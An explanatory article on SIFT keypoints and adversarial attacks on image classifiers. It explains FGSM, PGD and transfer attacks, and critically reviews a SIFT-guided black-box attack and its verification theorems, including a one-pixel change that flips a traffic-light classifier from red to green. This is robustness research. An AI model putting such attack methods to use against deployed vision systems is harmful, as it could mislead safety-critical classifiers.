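# Scale-invariant keypoints as places to perturb an image, and whether invariance makes adversarial attacks transfer

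## What are SIFT keypoints, adversarial perturbations and transferability?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "traffic light". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to those values that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Most methods for finding one use the network itself to learn which pixels its answer depends on. A few researchers have instead chosen the pixels with the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an object recognition algorithm that picks out distinctive points in an image, called keypoints, and can find them again after the image has changed in size or angle. The reasoning is that because SIFT can still find its keypoints after such changes, a perturbation placed there should survive them as well. A wider question is whether invariance of any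 kind helps a perturbation computed on one network to fool another.

### How SIFT finds and describes a keypoint

David Lowe, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, introduced SIFT in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999) and set out its standard form in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004). He wanted to recognise a known object in a new photograph, where it might appear larger, tilted or partly hidden. SIFT reduces a picture to local landmarks, called keypoints, and looks for the same ones in the new photograph. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels has about 2,000 of them, and three matched keypoints that agree on the object's position are enough to propose that the object is present.

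The algorithm starts by blurring. It convolves the image I with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting function of width σ, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings:

L(x, y, σ) = G(x, y, σ) ∗ I(x, y)

A small σ removes only fine grain, and a large one leaves only the broad shapes. Lowe blurs at a series of widths, each larger than the last by a constant factor k, with three steps to every doubling of σ (so k is about 1.26). After each doubling the algorithm keeps only every second pixel in each row and column and carries on with the smaller image, which saves a great deal of computation. It then subtracts each blurred image from the next one up:

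D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

This difference of Gaussians is far from zero wherever the image contains something about as large as the blur, such as a spot that the narrower blur preserves and the wider one smears out. It closely approximates (k − 1)σ²∇²G, where ∇²G is a second-derivative filter. The factor σ² keeps the filter's output from shrinking as the blur grows, so that responses to large and small spots can be compared fairly. The factor k − 1 is the same at every blur width, so it doesn't change where the peaks are.

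A candidate keypoint is a peak or trough of D in position and size together, so each point has a size as well as a location. The algorithm compares each value with 26 neighbours: eight around it in the same difference image, nine in the image above and nine in the one below. It keeps the point only if its value is higher than all of them or lower than all of them. In Lowe's example, a white disc on a black background yields a single extremum, at the disc's centre and at the blur width that fits the disc.

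Many candidates are too fragile to be of use. The algorithm fits a quadratic surface to the values around each one, which places it more finely than the pixel grid allows, and reads off D at the fitted peak. The magnitude of that value is the keypoint's response, the strength with which the detector registers it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Lowe discards every candidate whose response is below 0.03, since a little noise could create or erase it. Another test removes points that lie along an edge. Such a point can have a strong response but a vague position: slide it along the edge and hardly anything changes. D then curves sharply across the edge and barely at all along it, so Lowe takes the 2 × 2 matrix H of second derivatives of D and keeps the point only if

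Tr(H)² / Det(H) < (r + 1)² / r, with r = 10,

which holds when the larger curvature is less than ten times the smaller. In one picture of 233 by 189 pixels, 832 candidates shrank to 729 after the contrast test and to 536 after the edge test.

SIFT then gives each remaining keypoint an orientation. It takes the image blurred to the width that matches the keypoint and measures the brightness gradient at every pixel around the point, meaning how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction it rises. It sorts these gradients by direction into 36 bins of 10 degrees, giving more weight to steeper and nearer ones, and takes the highest peak as the keypoint's orientation. If another peak is at least 80% as high, SIFT creates an extra keypoint at the same place with that orientation, which happens at about 15% of points.

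Finally, the algorithm describes the keypoint's surroundings so that it can recognise the point elsewhere. It lays a grid of 16 by 16 samples over the keypoint, spaced according to the keypoint's size and turned to its orientation, and groups the samples into a 4 by 4 arrangement of cells. Within each cell, it adds up the gradients by direction in eight bins. The 16 cells together give 128 numbers, which form the descriptor. (The 1999 version had 160, from two levels of blur.) The cells are deliberately coarse so that a gradient can shift by up to four samples and still land in the same cell. A slight distortion of shape therefore changes the numbers only slightly.

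### What stays the same and what moves along

The "scale-invariant" in SIFT's name covers two properties, invariance and covariance. Tuytelaars and Mikolajczyk (2008), in *Local Invariant Feature Detectors*, call a function invariant under a transformation if its value stays the same when its input is transformed, and covariant if its value is transformed in the same way as the input. If you rotate a flat shape, its area stays the same, so area is invariant, while its long axis rotates with it, so the axis's direction is covariant. For an image x and a transformation g, an invariant function f satisfies f(gx) = f(x) and a covariant function ψ satisfies ψ(gx) = gψ(x). They point out that the features commonly called invariant are only covariant. The descriptors are usually invariant because of a normalising step.

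Take a pale, slightly lopsided blob on a dark ground (a perfectly round one would have no dominant gradient direction). Measure positions in pixels from the centre of the image, with the vertical axis pointing up, and suppose that SIFT finds a keypoint at (100, 40) with a size σ of 8 pixels and an orientation of 20 degrees. Now halve the image and turn it 90 degrees anticlockwise. Lenc and Vedaldi (2016), in *Learning Covariant Feature Detectors*, give the conditions that the new keypoint must meet. If s is the change of scale, R the rotation and T any shift, then a keypoint at P₁ with size σ₁ and orientation R₁ must reappear with

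P₂ = sRP₁ + T, σ₂ = sσ₁, R₂ = RR₁.

Here s is ½, T is zero, and R sends (x, y) to (−y, x).

| | Original image | Halved and turned by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Position | (100, 40) | (−20, 50) |
| Size σ | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Orientation | 20° | 110° |
| Descriptor | 128 numbers | nearly the same 128 numbers |

The descriptor hardly changes because the sampling grid has shrunk and turned with the blob, so each sample falls on the same part of the blob as before. The match is only approximate because the smaller image has a quarter of the pixels and has lost some fine detail.

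Some keypoints disappear when a real image is rotated or resized. Lowe tested the 1999 version of SIFT on 20 pictures with about 15,000 keypoints and counted how many reappeared at the predicted place and size. 85.4% reappeared after a 20-degree rotation, and 85.1% after the image was shrunk to 0.7 of its original size. When he also required the orientation to be correct to within 20 degrees, the figures fell to 81.0% and 80.3%. Even without the orientation requirement, SIFT lost about one keypoint in seven after a mild change of the kind it is designed to handle.

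Lowe claims only partial invariance to changes in lighting. Adding a constant to every pixel does not change the descriptor, because gradients are differences between pixels. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, and the algorithm cancels this by scaling the descriptor's 128 numbers to unit length. The descriptor is therefore exactly invariant to any combination of these two changes. It is not invariant when a camera saturates, or when a lamp moves and brightens one face of a solid object while dimming another, because these change some gradients far more than others. To reduce this effect, Lowe caps each number at 0.2, a value he chose by experiment, and rescales the list to unit length. This gives less weight to the largest gradients and more to the spread of directions, but it does not remove the effect entirely.

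The detector's fixed threshold makes it sensitive to contrast. Halving an image's contrast halves D everywhere. The peaks stay in the same places, and the edge test gives the same result because it uses a ratio, but a point with a response of 0.04 drops to 0.02 and fails the threshold of 0.03.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Neural networks have since replaced SIFT as the usual way to recognise objects. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's answer on every image they tried by making pixel changes that a person could hardly see. For an image x, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that makes the network give x + r a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They used this method to make AlexNet, an early image network, label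 a random handful of pictures as ostriches.

A general definition sets a budget for the change. The one in Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, the work that uses SIFT to guide its search, comes to this: given a network N, an image x that N classifies correctly, and a distance d, an adversarial example is an image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and N(x′) ≠ N(x).

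The attack is targeted if N(x′) has to be one particular class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The formula uses a small distance between the original and perturbed images as a proxy for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance in use perfectly measures similarity as humans perceive it.

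Two distances matter most here. The L0 distance is the number of values that differ between x and x′. The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any one value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, a common choice, an attacker can change every value by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Setting 50 pixels to pure white changes at most 150 values, so the L0 distance is small, but if any of those pixels was black, the L∞ distance is as large as it can be. Attacks that keep L0 small are called sparse attacks, and they usually make large changes to the few pixels they alter.

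L0 distances from different papers are not always directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three channels change, whereas Wicker and colleagues count each changed channel value separately. The same perturbation can therefore be three times as large by the second method.

### One gradient step, or many

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such a small change to an image can greatly affect a model's output. The linear model multiplies each of the image's n values by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The L∞ distance stays at ε regardless of the image's size, but the change in score grows with n, which is very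 large for an image. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its contributions cancel on average.

Their hypothesis was that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them, with a gradient in place of the weights. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which to push so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε that way:

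x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a step of ε = 0.25 made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images and a much more accurate neural network misclassify 89.4%. This step is large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits.

A single step relies on the gradient at x holding good all the way to the edge of the budget, which on a curved loss surface it need not do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each:

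xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The projection Π moves the image to the nearest point in the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε so that it differs by exactly ε. FGSM is the special case of PGD with one full-sized step. PGD also usually starts at a random point within the region, and the attacker can restart it from others.

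Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. Their evidence was empirical, and they allowed that there might be isolated points with far higher loss that gradients do not lead to. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard attack for testing defences. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that using FGSM alone understates how vulnerable a network is.

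### Access, surrogates and targets

Both formulas need the gradient, which requires access to the network's parameters. An attack with that access is a white-box attack, and one without it is a black-box attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attackers into those who see the network's score for each class, those who see only its final label, and those who see no output and depend on transfer. An attacker who sees scores or labels can repeatedly submit an altered image and use the result to adjust the next one, as the SIFT-guided search does.

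In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and then applies it to a target, a different model. The definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) requires that the attacker send the target no queries while making the perturbation. Transferability is the degree to which perturbations computed on a surrogate also fool targets. A black-box attack that succeeds by querying the model it attacks therefore does not demonstrate transferability, because it involves only one model.

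Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed the effect in 2013. They trained two small digit classifiers with hidden layers of different sizes and, for each one, found perturbations that made it fail on every image. Perturbations computed on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and those computed on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. These rates are low, but random noise a little more than one and a half times as strong as the perturbations never fooled either network. Noise about five times as strong fooled the smaller network 5% of the time and the larger one 4.3%.

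The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of images whose predicted class the perturbation changes, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Wang and colleagues use the share of adversarial examples that the target model mislabels, so an image that the target would have mislabeled anyway adds to the score unless the experimenter removes it beforehand. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the perturbation, which makes it easier to compare targets that differ in accuracy.

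A benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much an attack's success rate on the surrogate can differ from its success rate on other networks. They used 1,000 images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM, in the table below, repeats FGSM in ten small steps, which is in effect PGD without the random start. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a different design.

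| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |

The ten steps make the attack on the surrogate almost perfect but weaken it on all three targets, so a high success rate on one network is a poor guide to transfer. A plausible explanation is that the extra steps exploit quirks of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share.

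### Three things that may be invariant

Invariance can be a property of the detector's output, the network's prediction or the perturbation's effect. These are easy to confuse because all three are called invariance and involve the same transformations, rotation and resizing.

SIFT's invariance is a property of the detector's output. If g rotates or shrinks an image x, the keypoints of gx are roughly the keypoints of x moved by g, with roughly the same descriptors. Invariance of a prediction is a property of a particular network N. It means that N(gx) = N(x), so the network gives the rotated or shrunk image the same label as the original. We cannot tell from the mathematics of SIFT whether a given network has this property, or for how large a rotation.

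The effect of a perturbation depends on both the network and the altered image. Suppose a perturbation δ fools the network N on an image x, so that N(x + δ) is wrong. Its effect survives a transformation g if N(g(x + δ)) is also wrong. For example, a printed copy of the altered image might still fool the network when photographed from further away. SIFT could locate the keypoint at exactly the right place in such a photograph even if the perturbation no longer fooled the network, which never runs SIFT.

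A network's own invariance is more closely connected to the effect. If N gave every image, including perturbed ones, the same label as its transformed copy, then N(g(x + δ)) would equal N(x + δ), and a successful perturbation would still work after any such transformation. This does not follow if N is invariant only on ordinary photographs, because the attacker has deliberately made x + δ unusual.

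Wicker and colleagues write that "since the SIFT method is scale and rotation invariant" they can counter claims that adversarial examples stop working when the scale or angle changes. But their method uses only the position, size and response of each SIFT keypoint, and leaves out the descriptor, which is the part Lowe designed to stay the same under such changes.

In transfer, the image stays the same and a different network N′ replaces N. A perturbation might fool the surrogate N however the image is rotated, yet fail on the target N′ even when the image is upright. It could also fool both networks on the upright image but stop working on both after a small rotation.

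## Why use an object-recognition detector to choose where to perturb an image?

An attacker who cannot compute a network's gradients has to find out by trial which pixels matter, and there are far too many combinations to try. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ ways to choose five of them, not counting the choice of new values. To search in a sensible order without any access to the network, Wicker and colleagues first run SIFT on the image and begin near its keypoints. At the density Lowe reports, an image of this size would have about 400 keypoints.

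### The case for keypoints

The practical part of the argument for SIFT is easy to accept. An attacker may not have the network's parameters, or may have an old copy of a network that has since been trained further. The attacker could train a surrogate on the target's outputs, but this takes a great many queries. SIFT needs only the image, runs quickly and gives the same keypoints every time.

Keypoints take little computation to find, but it is harder to establish whether they are good places to perturb. Wicker and colleagues call SIFT "a reasonable proxy for human perception" because people also take in an image as a set of features of various sizes and strengths. They don't compare keypoints with any record of where people look, however. A keypoint is a patch that is lighter or darker than its surroundings, so the glint on a car's bumper can qualify as easily as the lamp of a traffic light.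 They also hypothesize that when a network misclassifies an altered image, the image's basic structural elements must have played an important part, so an attacker should target those elements. They present this as a hypothesis to test.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues had observed that different networks' gradients are nearly orthogonal, although some perturbations fool several networks. From this, Wicker and colleagues infer that a perturbation that transfers does not depend on one network's gradient and "may be specific to the input". If that were right, starting from the image would be a natural way to find such perturbations. But a perturbation computed from one network's gradient can transfer even when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. Suppose that two networks' gradients have the same sign at 52% of an image's 150,528 values, and that the gradients' entries all have similar magnitudes.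 The gradients are then almost orthogonal. In the linear approximation, a sign step computed on one network still raises the other's loss by about 15 times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, because the slight agreement adds up over so many values.

They are more careful in an appendix, where they write that "it would not be prudent to assume" that SIFT and every convolutional network detect the same features. The attack therefore treats the keypoints as a first guess and updates their weights as it receives the network's outputs. In one example, they pushed a single image towards four different wrong classes, with one unrefined run for each. It took 572 pixel changes to reach "crane", 1,895 to reach "bell", 2,172 to reach "fountain" and 2,553 to reach "castle", and the final weights were distributed differently over the image each time. SIFT's initial weights are the same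 whatever the target class, so they can't be the best ones for all four.

### From keypoints to probabilities

Write cᵢ for the position of keypoint i, sᵢ for its size and rᵢ for its response. The attack places a two-dimensional Gaussian over the position, with the size as its width, and gives it a weight equal to the keypoint's share of the total response:

Gᵢ(p) = 1/(2πsᵢ²) · exp(−‖p − cᵢ‖² / 2sᵢ²), φᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

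The weighted sum of these Gaussians, G(p) = Σᵢ φᵢ Gᵢ(p), is a Gaussian mixture. It gives every pixel p a probability, high near strong keypoints and low elsewhere. The attack samples from this distribution to choose which pixels to change.

Take an image with only two keypoints, A and B.

| | Keypoint A | Keypoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Weight φ | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Width s | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
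| Peak density of the Gaussian | 0.0099 | 0.0025 |
| Weighted peak density | 0.0075 | 0.0006 |

The attack is 12 times as likely to pick the pixel at the centre of A as the one at the centre of B. A factor of three comes from the responses and a factor of four from the widths, since B's Gaussian is twice as wide and spreads its probability over four times the area. The method therefore concentrates on small, high-contrast details. The responses in this example are realistic, since the detector keeps points with a response of at least about 0.013 under the default settings of OpenCV, the open-source vision library whose SIFT code Wicker and colleagues use.

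Wicker and colleagues' printed formula for the mixture has a product sign where it needs a sum. A product of Gaussians is, up to a constant, a single Gaussian whose peak lies between the original peaks. If A were at x = 20 and B at x = 100, the product would peak at x = 36, which is four of A's widths from A and eight of B's widths from B. The weights would only multiply the whole curve by a constant, so they would not affect where it peaks.

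They also describe the horizontal and vertical parts as separable, and compute them independently. That works for one Gaussian but not for a mixture. If A is at (20, 30) and B at (100, 80), drawing x from one mixture and y from another produces two ghost keypoints, at (20, 80) and (100, 30), which between them take 37.5% of the draws. Their account of the search avoids both problems: it first picks a keypoint by weight and then a pixel from that keypoint's own Gaussian, which is the correct way to sample a mixture. So the errors may be confined to the printed formulas. (The text also calls the size a variance, whereas the formula uses it as a standard deviation. With the variance reading, the ratio in the example would be 6 instead of 12.)

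They also describe size and response incorrectly, and these errors have wider consequences. They write that SIFT calculates a keypoint's size from the magnitude of a gradient vector. In Lowe's algorithm, the size is the blur width at which the point stands out most. OpenCV stores twice that width, which its documentation defines as the diameter of the neighbourhood that matters. An attack that uses this diameter as the standard deviation, as the printed formula does, scatters its changes well beyond the keypoint, with only about 12% of the draws landing inside the circle of that diameter.

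A keypoint's response measures local contrast, both in Lowe's method and in OpenCV. The paper mistakenly describes it as coming from how well the keypoint persists across different sizes of the image. If that were true, the attack would favour keypoints that survive resizing, which would be a starting point for arguing that perturbations placed there might be robust to resizing too. Because the response measures contrast, the attack favours whatever differs most sharply from its immediate surroundings.

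Two details of the detector also affect the weights. When SIFT assigns two orientations to one place, it creates two keypoints with the same position, size and response. The attack ignores orientation, so it counts that place twice. SIFT also searches the image at repeatedly halved sizes, and the OpenCV code ignores a five-pixel border at each size. When a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit has been reduced to 14 by 14, only a four-by-four square is left to search, and after the next halving nothing is left. SIFT therefore has little chance of finding large features in the small images that researchers often use as benchmarks.

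### A game and a tree search

Wicker and colleagues describe the search as a game in which two players take turns. Player I names a keypoint. Player II then chooses a set of pixels and a direction, plus or minus, and the move adds a fixed amount τ to the values of those pixels or subtracts it. Play goes on from the altered image until the network gives it the wrong class that the attacker wants, or until it lies further than d from the original. The final image has a severity,

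sev(x′) = ‖x − x′‖ + e · H(x, x′),

where the first term is an ordinary distance such as L0. H measures how far the keypoint mixture has changed, by a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the constant e sets how much that counts. They set e to zero when they compare their attack with others. The reward is 1/sev. With L0 as the distance, an attack that succeeds after changing five values earns 0.2, and one that needs ten earns 0.1. A play that leaves the permitted region without success also earns 1/sev, but with e at zero this is less than 1/d, and so less than any success inside the region can earn.

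Player I always tries to maximize the reward. Player II can act as a cooperator that picks the most damaging pixels, an adversary that picks the least damaging ones, or "nature", which draws pixels from the Gaussian mixture and chooses the direction at random. The range between the severities under the cooperator and the adversary indicates how much the outcome depends on the exact pixels once player I has chosen the keypoints. In the experiments, player II cooperates, so the game is effectively a single search that makes each decision in two stages.

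The number of possible plays rules out an exact solution. The paper puts it at roughly 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, for images the size of an MNIST digit, and at 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, for the larger photographs of ImageNet. So the attack samples plays with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The tree has the original image at its root and an altered image at every other node, one level deeper for each change. Each round of the search has four steps:

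1. Starting at the root, it follows the most promising branches down to an image that it has not yet explored.
2. It adds that image's possible successors to the tree.
3. From there it plays on at random, choosing keypoints by response and pixels from their Gaussians, until the play ends.
4. It passes the reward back up the branch, so that every node on the way has a running total and a count of visits.

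After spending long enough on this, the search moves the root to the child with the best average reward and continues from there.

To decide which branch is most promising, the search uses an upper confidence bound. For a branch j with average reward r̄ⱼ and nⱼ visits, under a parent with n visits, it computes

r̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

and picks the branch with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for branches that it has rarely tried. Suppose that in 100 visits the search has tried keypoint A 80 times, with an average reward of 0.10, and keypoint B 20 times, with an average of 0.05. A scores 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44 and B scores 0.05 + 0.68 = 0.73, so the search tries B next, even though A has been twice as rewarding. This is how the attack corrects SIFT's first guess: a weak keypoint gets its chance, and a strong one that achieves nothing loses its lead.

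The correction is slow, however, because rewards of 1/sev are small, the differences between them are smaller still, and the bonus takes thousands of visits to shrink to the same size. If the averages in the example stayed at 0.10 and 0.05, B would still receive about a fifth of the visits after 10,000 rounds. The random play in the third step always uses SIFT's original responses as its weights. In a short run, the keypoints' initial weights therefore have considerable influence on which pixels the attack tries, and the network's outputs have less than the term "re-weighting" implies.

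### What the theorems guarantee

Wicker and colleagues prove that, when player II cooperates, a completed search finds the least severe adversarial example on a regular grid of images around the original. In each grid image, every value differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ. The proof shows that some sequence of moves leads to each image on the grid, so a search that tries every sequence checks them all.

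The proof does not depend on SIFT, because the formal rules let player II change any pixels in the image, whichever keypoint player I has named. The theorem would still hold if a single arbitrary point replaced all the keypoints. Wicker and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in another appendix, where they discuss inputs other than images. They write that any regular division of the input could replace the keypoints, and that the search would learn which parts matter even from random starting weights, only more slowly. Keypoints may make the search faster, but the theorems don't establish by how much.

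The formal statement has gaps. A move is defined as shifting all three colour channels of a pixel together, so some grid images of a colour image can't be reached unless a move can change one channel alone. The paper also states that every play can end, but player II could keep adding τ to a pixel and subtracting it forever. A rule against undoing moves would prevent this.

Completing the search is a more serious obstacle. For simplicity, each change in the experiments sets a pixel to its highest or lowest possible value instead of moving it by a small step of τ. Each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can therefore stay as it is, become black or become white, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁴ images. In practice, the program stops after 1/ε rounds without improvement, which is 10 or 20 rounds with the paper's settings of 0.1 and 0.05 for ε.

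This stopping rule doesn't guarantee an optimal result. Wicker and colleagues confirmed that the result was optimal for two MNIST digits, in each of which the attack changed two pixels. This was manageable because ruling out a one-pixel solution takes at most 1,568 queries. They also report clear convergence on a photograph of a great white shark, which a network classified as a tiger shark after the attack changed 113 pixels. Their evidence is a curve that levelled off within 20 simulations, which shows that the search had stopped finding anything better. But there are so many ways to choose 113 pixels that a much smaller perturbation could easily exist.

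The safety theorem is stronger. It is meant to establish that no adversarial example exists anywhere within distance d, including between the grid points. This requires drawing conclusions about all images from the grid images alone. A grid image is called a misclassification aggregator if, whenever the network misclassifies any image within L1 distance τ/2 of it, the network also misclassifies the grid image. (The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values.) The theorem states that if every grid image is an aggregator and the smallest severity the search can achieve is greater than d, the whole region is safe.

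The proof assumes that every image in the region lies within L1 distance τ/2 of some grid image. This is true for images with one pixel value, since no number is more than τ/2 from the nearest multiple of τ, but it is false for images with two. The point (τ/2, τ/2), in the middle of a grid square, is at L1 distance τ/2 + τ/2 = τ from all four corners. The points within L1 distance τ/2 of a corner form a diamond, and together the diamonds cover exactly half of the plane. In n dimensions they cover a fraction 1/n! of the space, which is a sixth for three values and practically nothing for the 784 values of an MNIST digit.

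This makes the theorem itself false as stated, not just its proof. A network with two inputs could give the right answer everywhere except in a tiny disc around (τ/2, τ/2). None of the diamonds touches the disc, so every grid image counts as an aggregator, and a complete search of the grid finds no adversarial example. Both conditions hold, so the theorem implies that the region is safe, even though it contains an adversarial example.

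The last step of the proof also requires severity to equal distance. If severity includes the keypoint term H, an adversarial example can lie within distance d and still have a severity above d, so the argument fails. The safety theorem therefore holds only when e is zero, which removes SIFT from the objective as well.

Nobody can check directly whether every grid image is an aggregator, so Wicker and colleagues offer a condition on the network. Suppose that the network is Lipschitz, meaning that its confidence in a class can change by at most ħ per unit of L1 distance. Take any two images that the network puts in different classes, and compare its confidence in the first image's class on each of them. Let ℓ be the smallest such difference over all pairs. They conclude that a grid with τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ is fine enough. With the correct covering distance of nτ/2, the condition becomes τ ≤ 2ℓ/(nħ),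 so the steps have to be 784 times smaller for MNIST and 3,072 times smaller for the colour images of CIFAR-10.

Even the corrected condition can't be met, because ℓ is zero. If an image of one class is gradually changed into an image of another, the label changes at some point, and two images on either side of that point can be chosen close enough together to make the difference in their confidences as small as one likes. The paper estimates ℓ at roughly 0.5 for MNIST and 0.05 for VGG16, though it warns that estimates can be too high. With ℓ at zero, no grid is fine enough, and the theorem doesn't apply to any network with more than one class. None of the paper's experiments relied on the theorem; Wicker and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have not yet found a safe network.

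### The follow-up by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), a group that includes all three of the original researchers, returned to the problem in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They keep the grid and the two players, but instead of the earlier theorem's yes-or-no answer, they seek the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from a given image to the nearest adversarial example. They also study a related problem, feature robustness, which is how well individual features of the image withstand perturbation. In that problem, the player who selects the features works against the player who alters the pixels.

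The proof has the correct covering distance, which is the furthest any image can be from the grid. This distance depends on the metric and, for an image with n values, is as follows.

| Distance | Furthest from the grid | MNIST (n = 784) with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of the changes) | nτ/2 | 39.2 |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | √n · τ/2 | 1.4 |
| L∞ (largest single change) | τ/2 | 0.05 |

The τ/2 of the earlier paper is correct for L∞, but the earlier proof used it for L1. Wu and colleagues also drop the global gap ℓ. In its place they use the margin at each grid image, which is the network's confidence in its chosen class minus its confidence in the runner-up. If ħ now stands for the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink, the condition in simplified form is

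ħ × (furthest distance from the grid) ≤ margin at the grid image.

When this holds, no image near the grid image can belong to a different class, because the margin can't fall to zero over so short a distance. Unlike ℓ, the margin is above zero at every grid image that does not lie exactly on a boundary between classes. If the network classifies the whole region correctly and the margin stays above some positive value throughout, a fine enough grid will satisfy the condition. The safe radius on the grid then differs from the true one by at most the distance in the table. The follow-up therefore repairs the mathematics without relying on keypoints.

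It can't prevent the computation from growing exponentially with the number of values in the image. Wu and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the safe radius. Monte Carlo tree search gives the upper bound, because any adversarial example it finds proves that the nearest one is no further away. For the lower bound they use A*, a search method that examines the nearest possibilities first, so everything closer than its current position is known to be safe, apart from the allowance for the grid. Either search can stop at any time and still give a valid bound, and the two bounds get closer the longer the searches run.

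The lower bound certifies safety, and it rises only as the search rules out everything nearer. If a step is a change of τ to one value, even an MNIST digit has up to 1,568 grid images one step from the original, about 1.2 million two steps away and about 640 million three steps away. Larger images are harder to search because every additional value multiplies the number of grid points. The upper bound is more useful in practice, but it is the size of the smallest successful attack found so far, and other attack methods can also provide one.

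Wu and colleagues compared their new program, DeepGame, with other attacks, but they ran it on what they call grey-box features, which draw on partial knowledge of the network, instead of SIFT keypoints. DeepGame's scores are therefore not evidence for using keypoints. The comparison does include SafeCV, the program from the SIFT paper, which needed an average L0 distance of 27.96 on MNIST and 9.19 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is close to the 9 reported in the SIFT paper, but the MNIST figure is about twice the 14.1 reported there. Differences in the networks, the images or the time allowed could explain the gap.

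## How well did SIFT-guided attacks work, and was it because of the keypoints?

Wicker and colleagues tried their search on two sets of small images, a traffic-light classifier and a few full-sized photographs. It fooled the networks, often by changing very few pixels. But every run they report started from SIFT keypoints, so we can't tell from their results whether the keypoints helped. Later benchmarks that compared the same program with its rivals give indirect evidence, as do attacks that start from randomly chosen pixels.

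### The original results

The main test used 1,000 random images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the search had about a minute per image. Wicker and colleagues compared its average L0 distance with those of two white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses gradient-based optimisation to find a small perturbation. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to find the pair of pixels that would most push the image towards a chosen wrong class, changes that pair and repeats. Its F and Z versions take the derivatives at different layers.

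| Attack | Access | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | white-box | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SIFT-guided search | black-box | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA-F | white-box | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA-Z | white-box | 20 | 20 |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the SIFT-guided search needed about one and a half times as many changes as Carlini and Wagner's attack, but fewer than either version of JSMA. That would be a good result for a method that has no access to the network's internals.

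The traffic-light test used the winning network from a competition run by the dashcam company Nexar. The network classifies images of 112 by 112 pixels as showing a red light, a green light or neither. On average, changing 4.85 of an image's 37,632 colour values was enough to change the classification, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image, including the time to read and write the files. Wicker and colleagues then tried to make the network classify as green the 500 images that it had not already classified that way. They succeeded on all 500, changing an average of 3.23 values and taking 0.21 seconds per image. Each move changes all three colour values of a pixel, so 3.23 values is just over one pixel. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

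These results may be due more to the network than to the search. The network is small, with three convolutional layers, and in some examples the search found a successful single pixel among 12,544 within eight simulations. The keypoints may have led the search to a few weak spots, or the images may have had so many weak spots that almost any starting point would have worked. Only a run from random locations could settle this, and the paper doesn't include one. Wu and colleagues give the same two averages, 4.85 and 3.23, for the same network, so they seem to be repeating the earlier result rather than reporting a new experiment.

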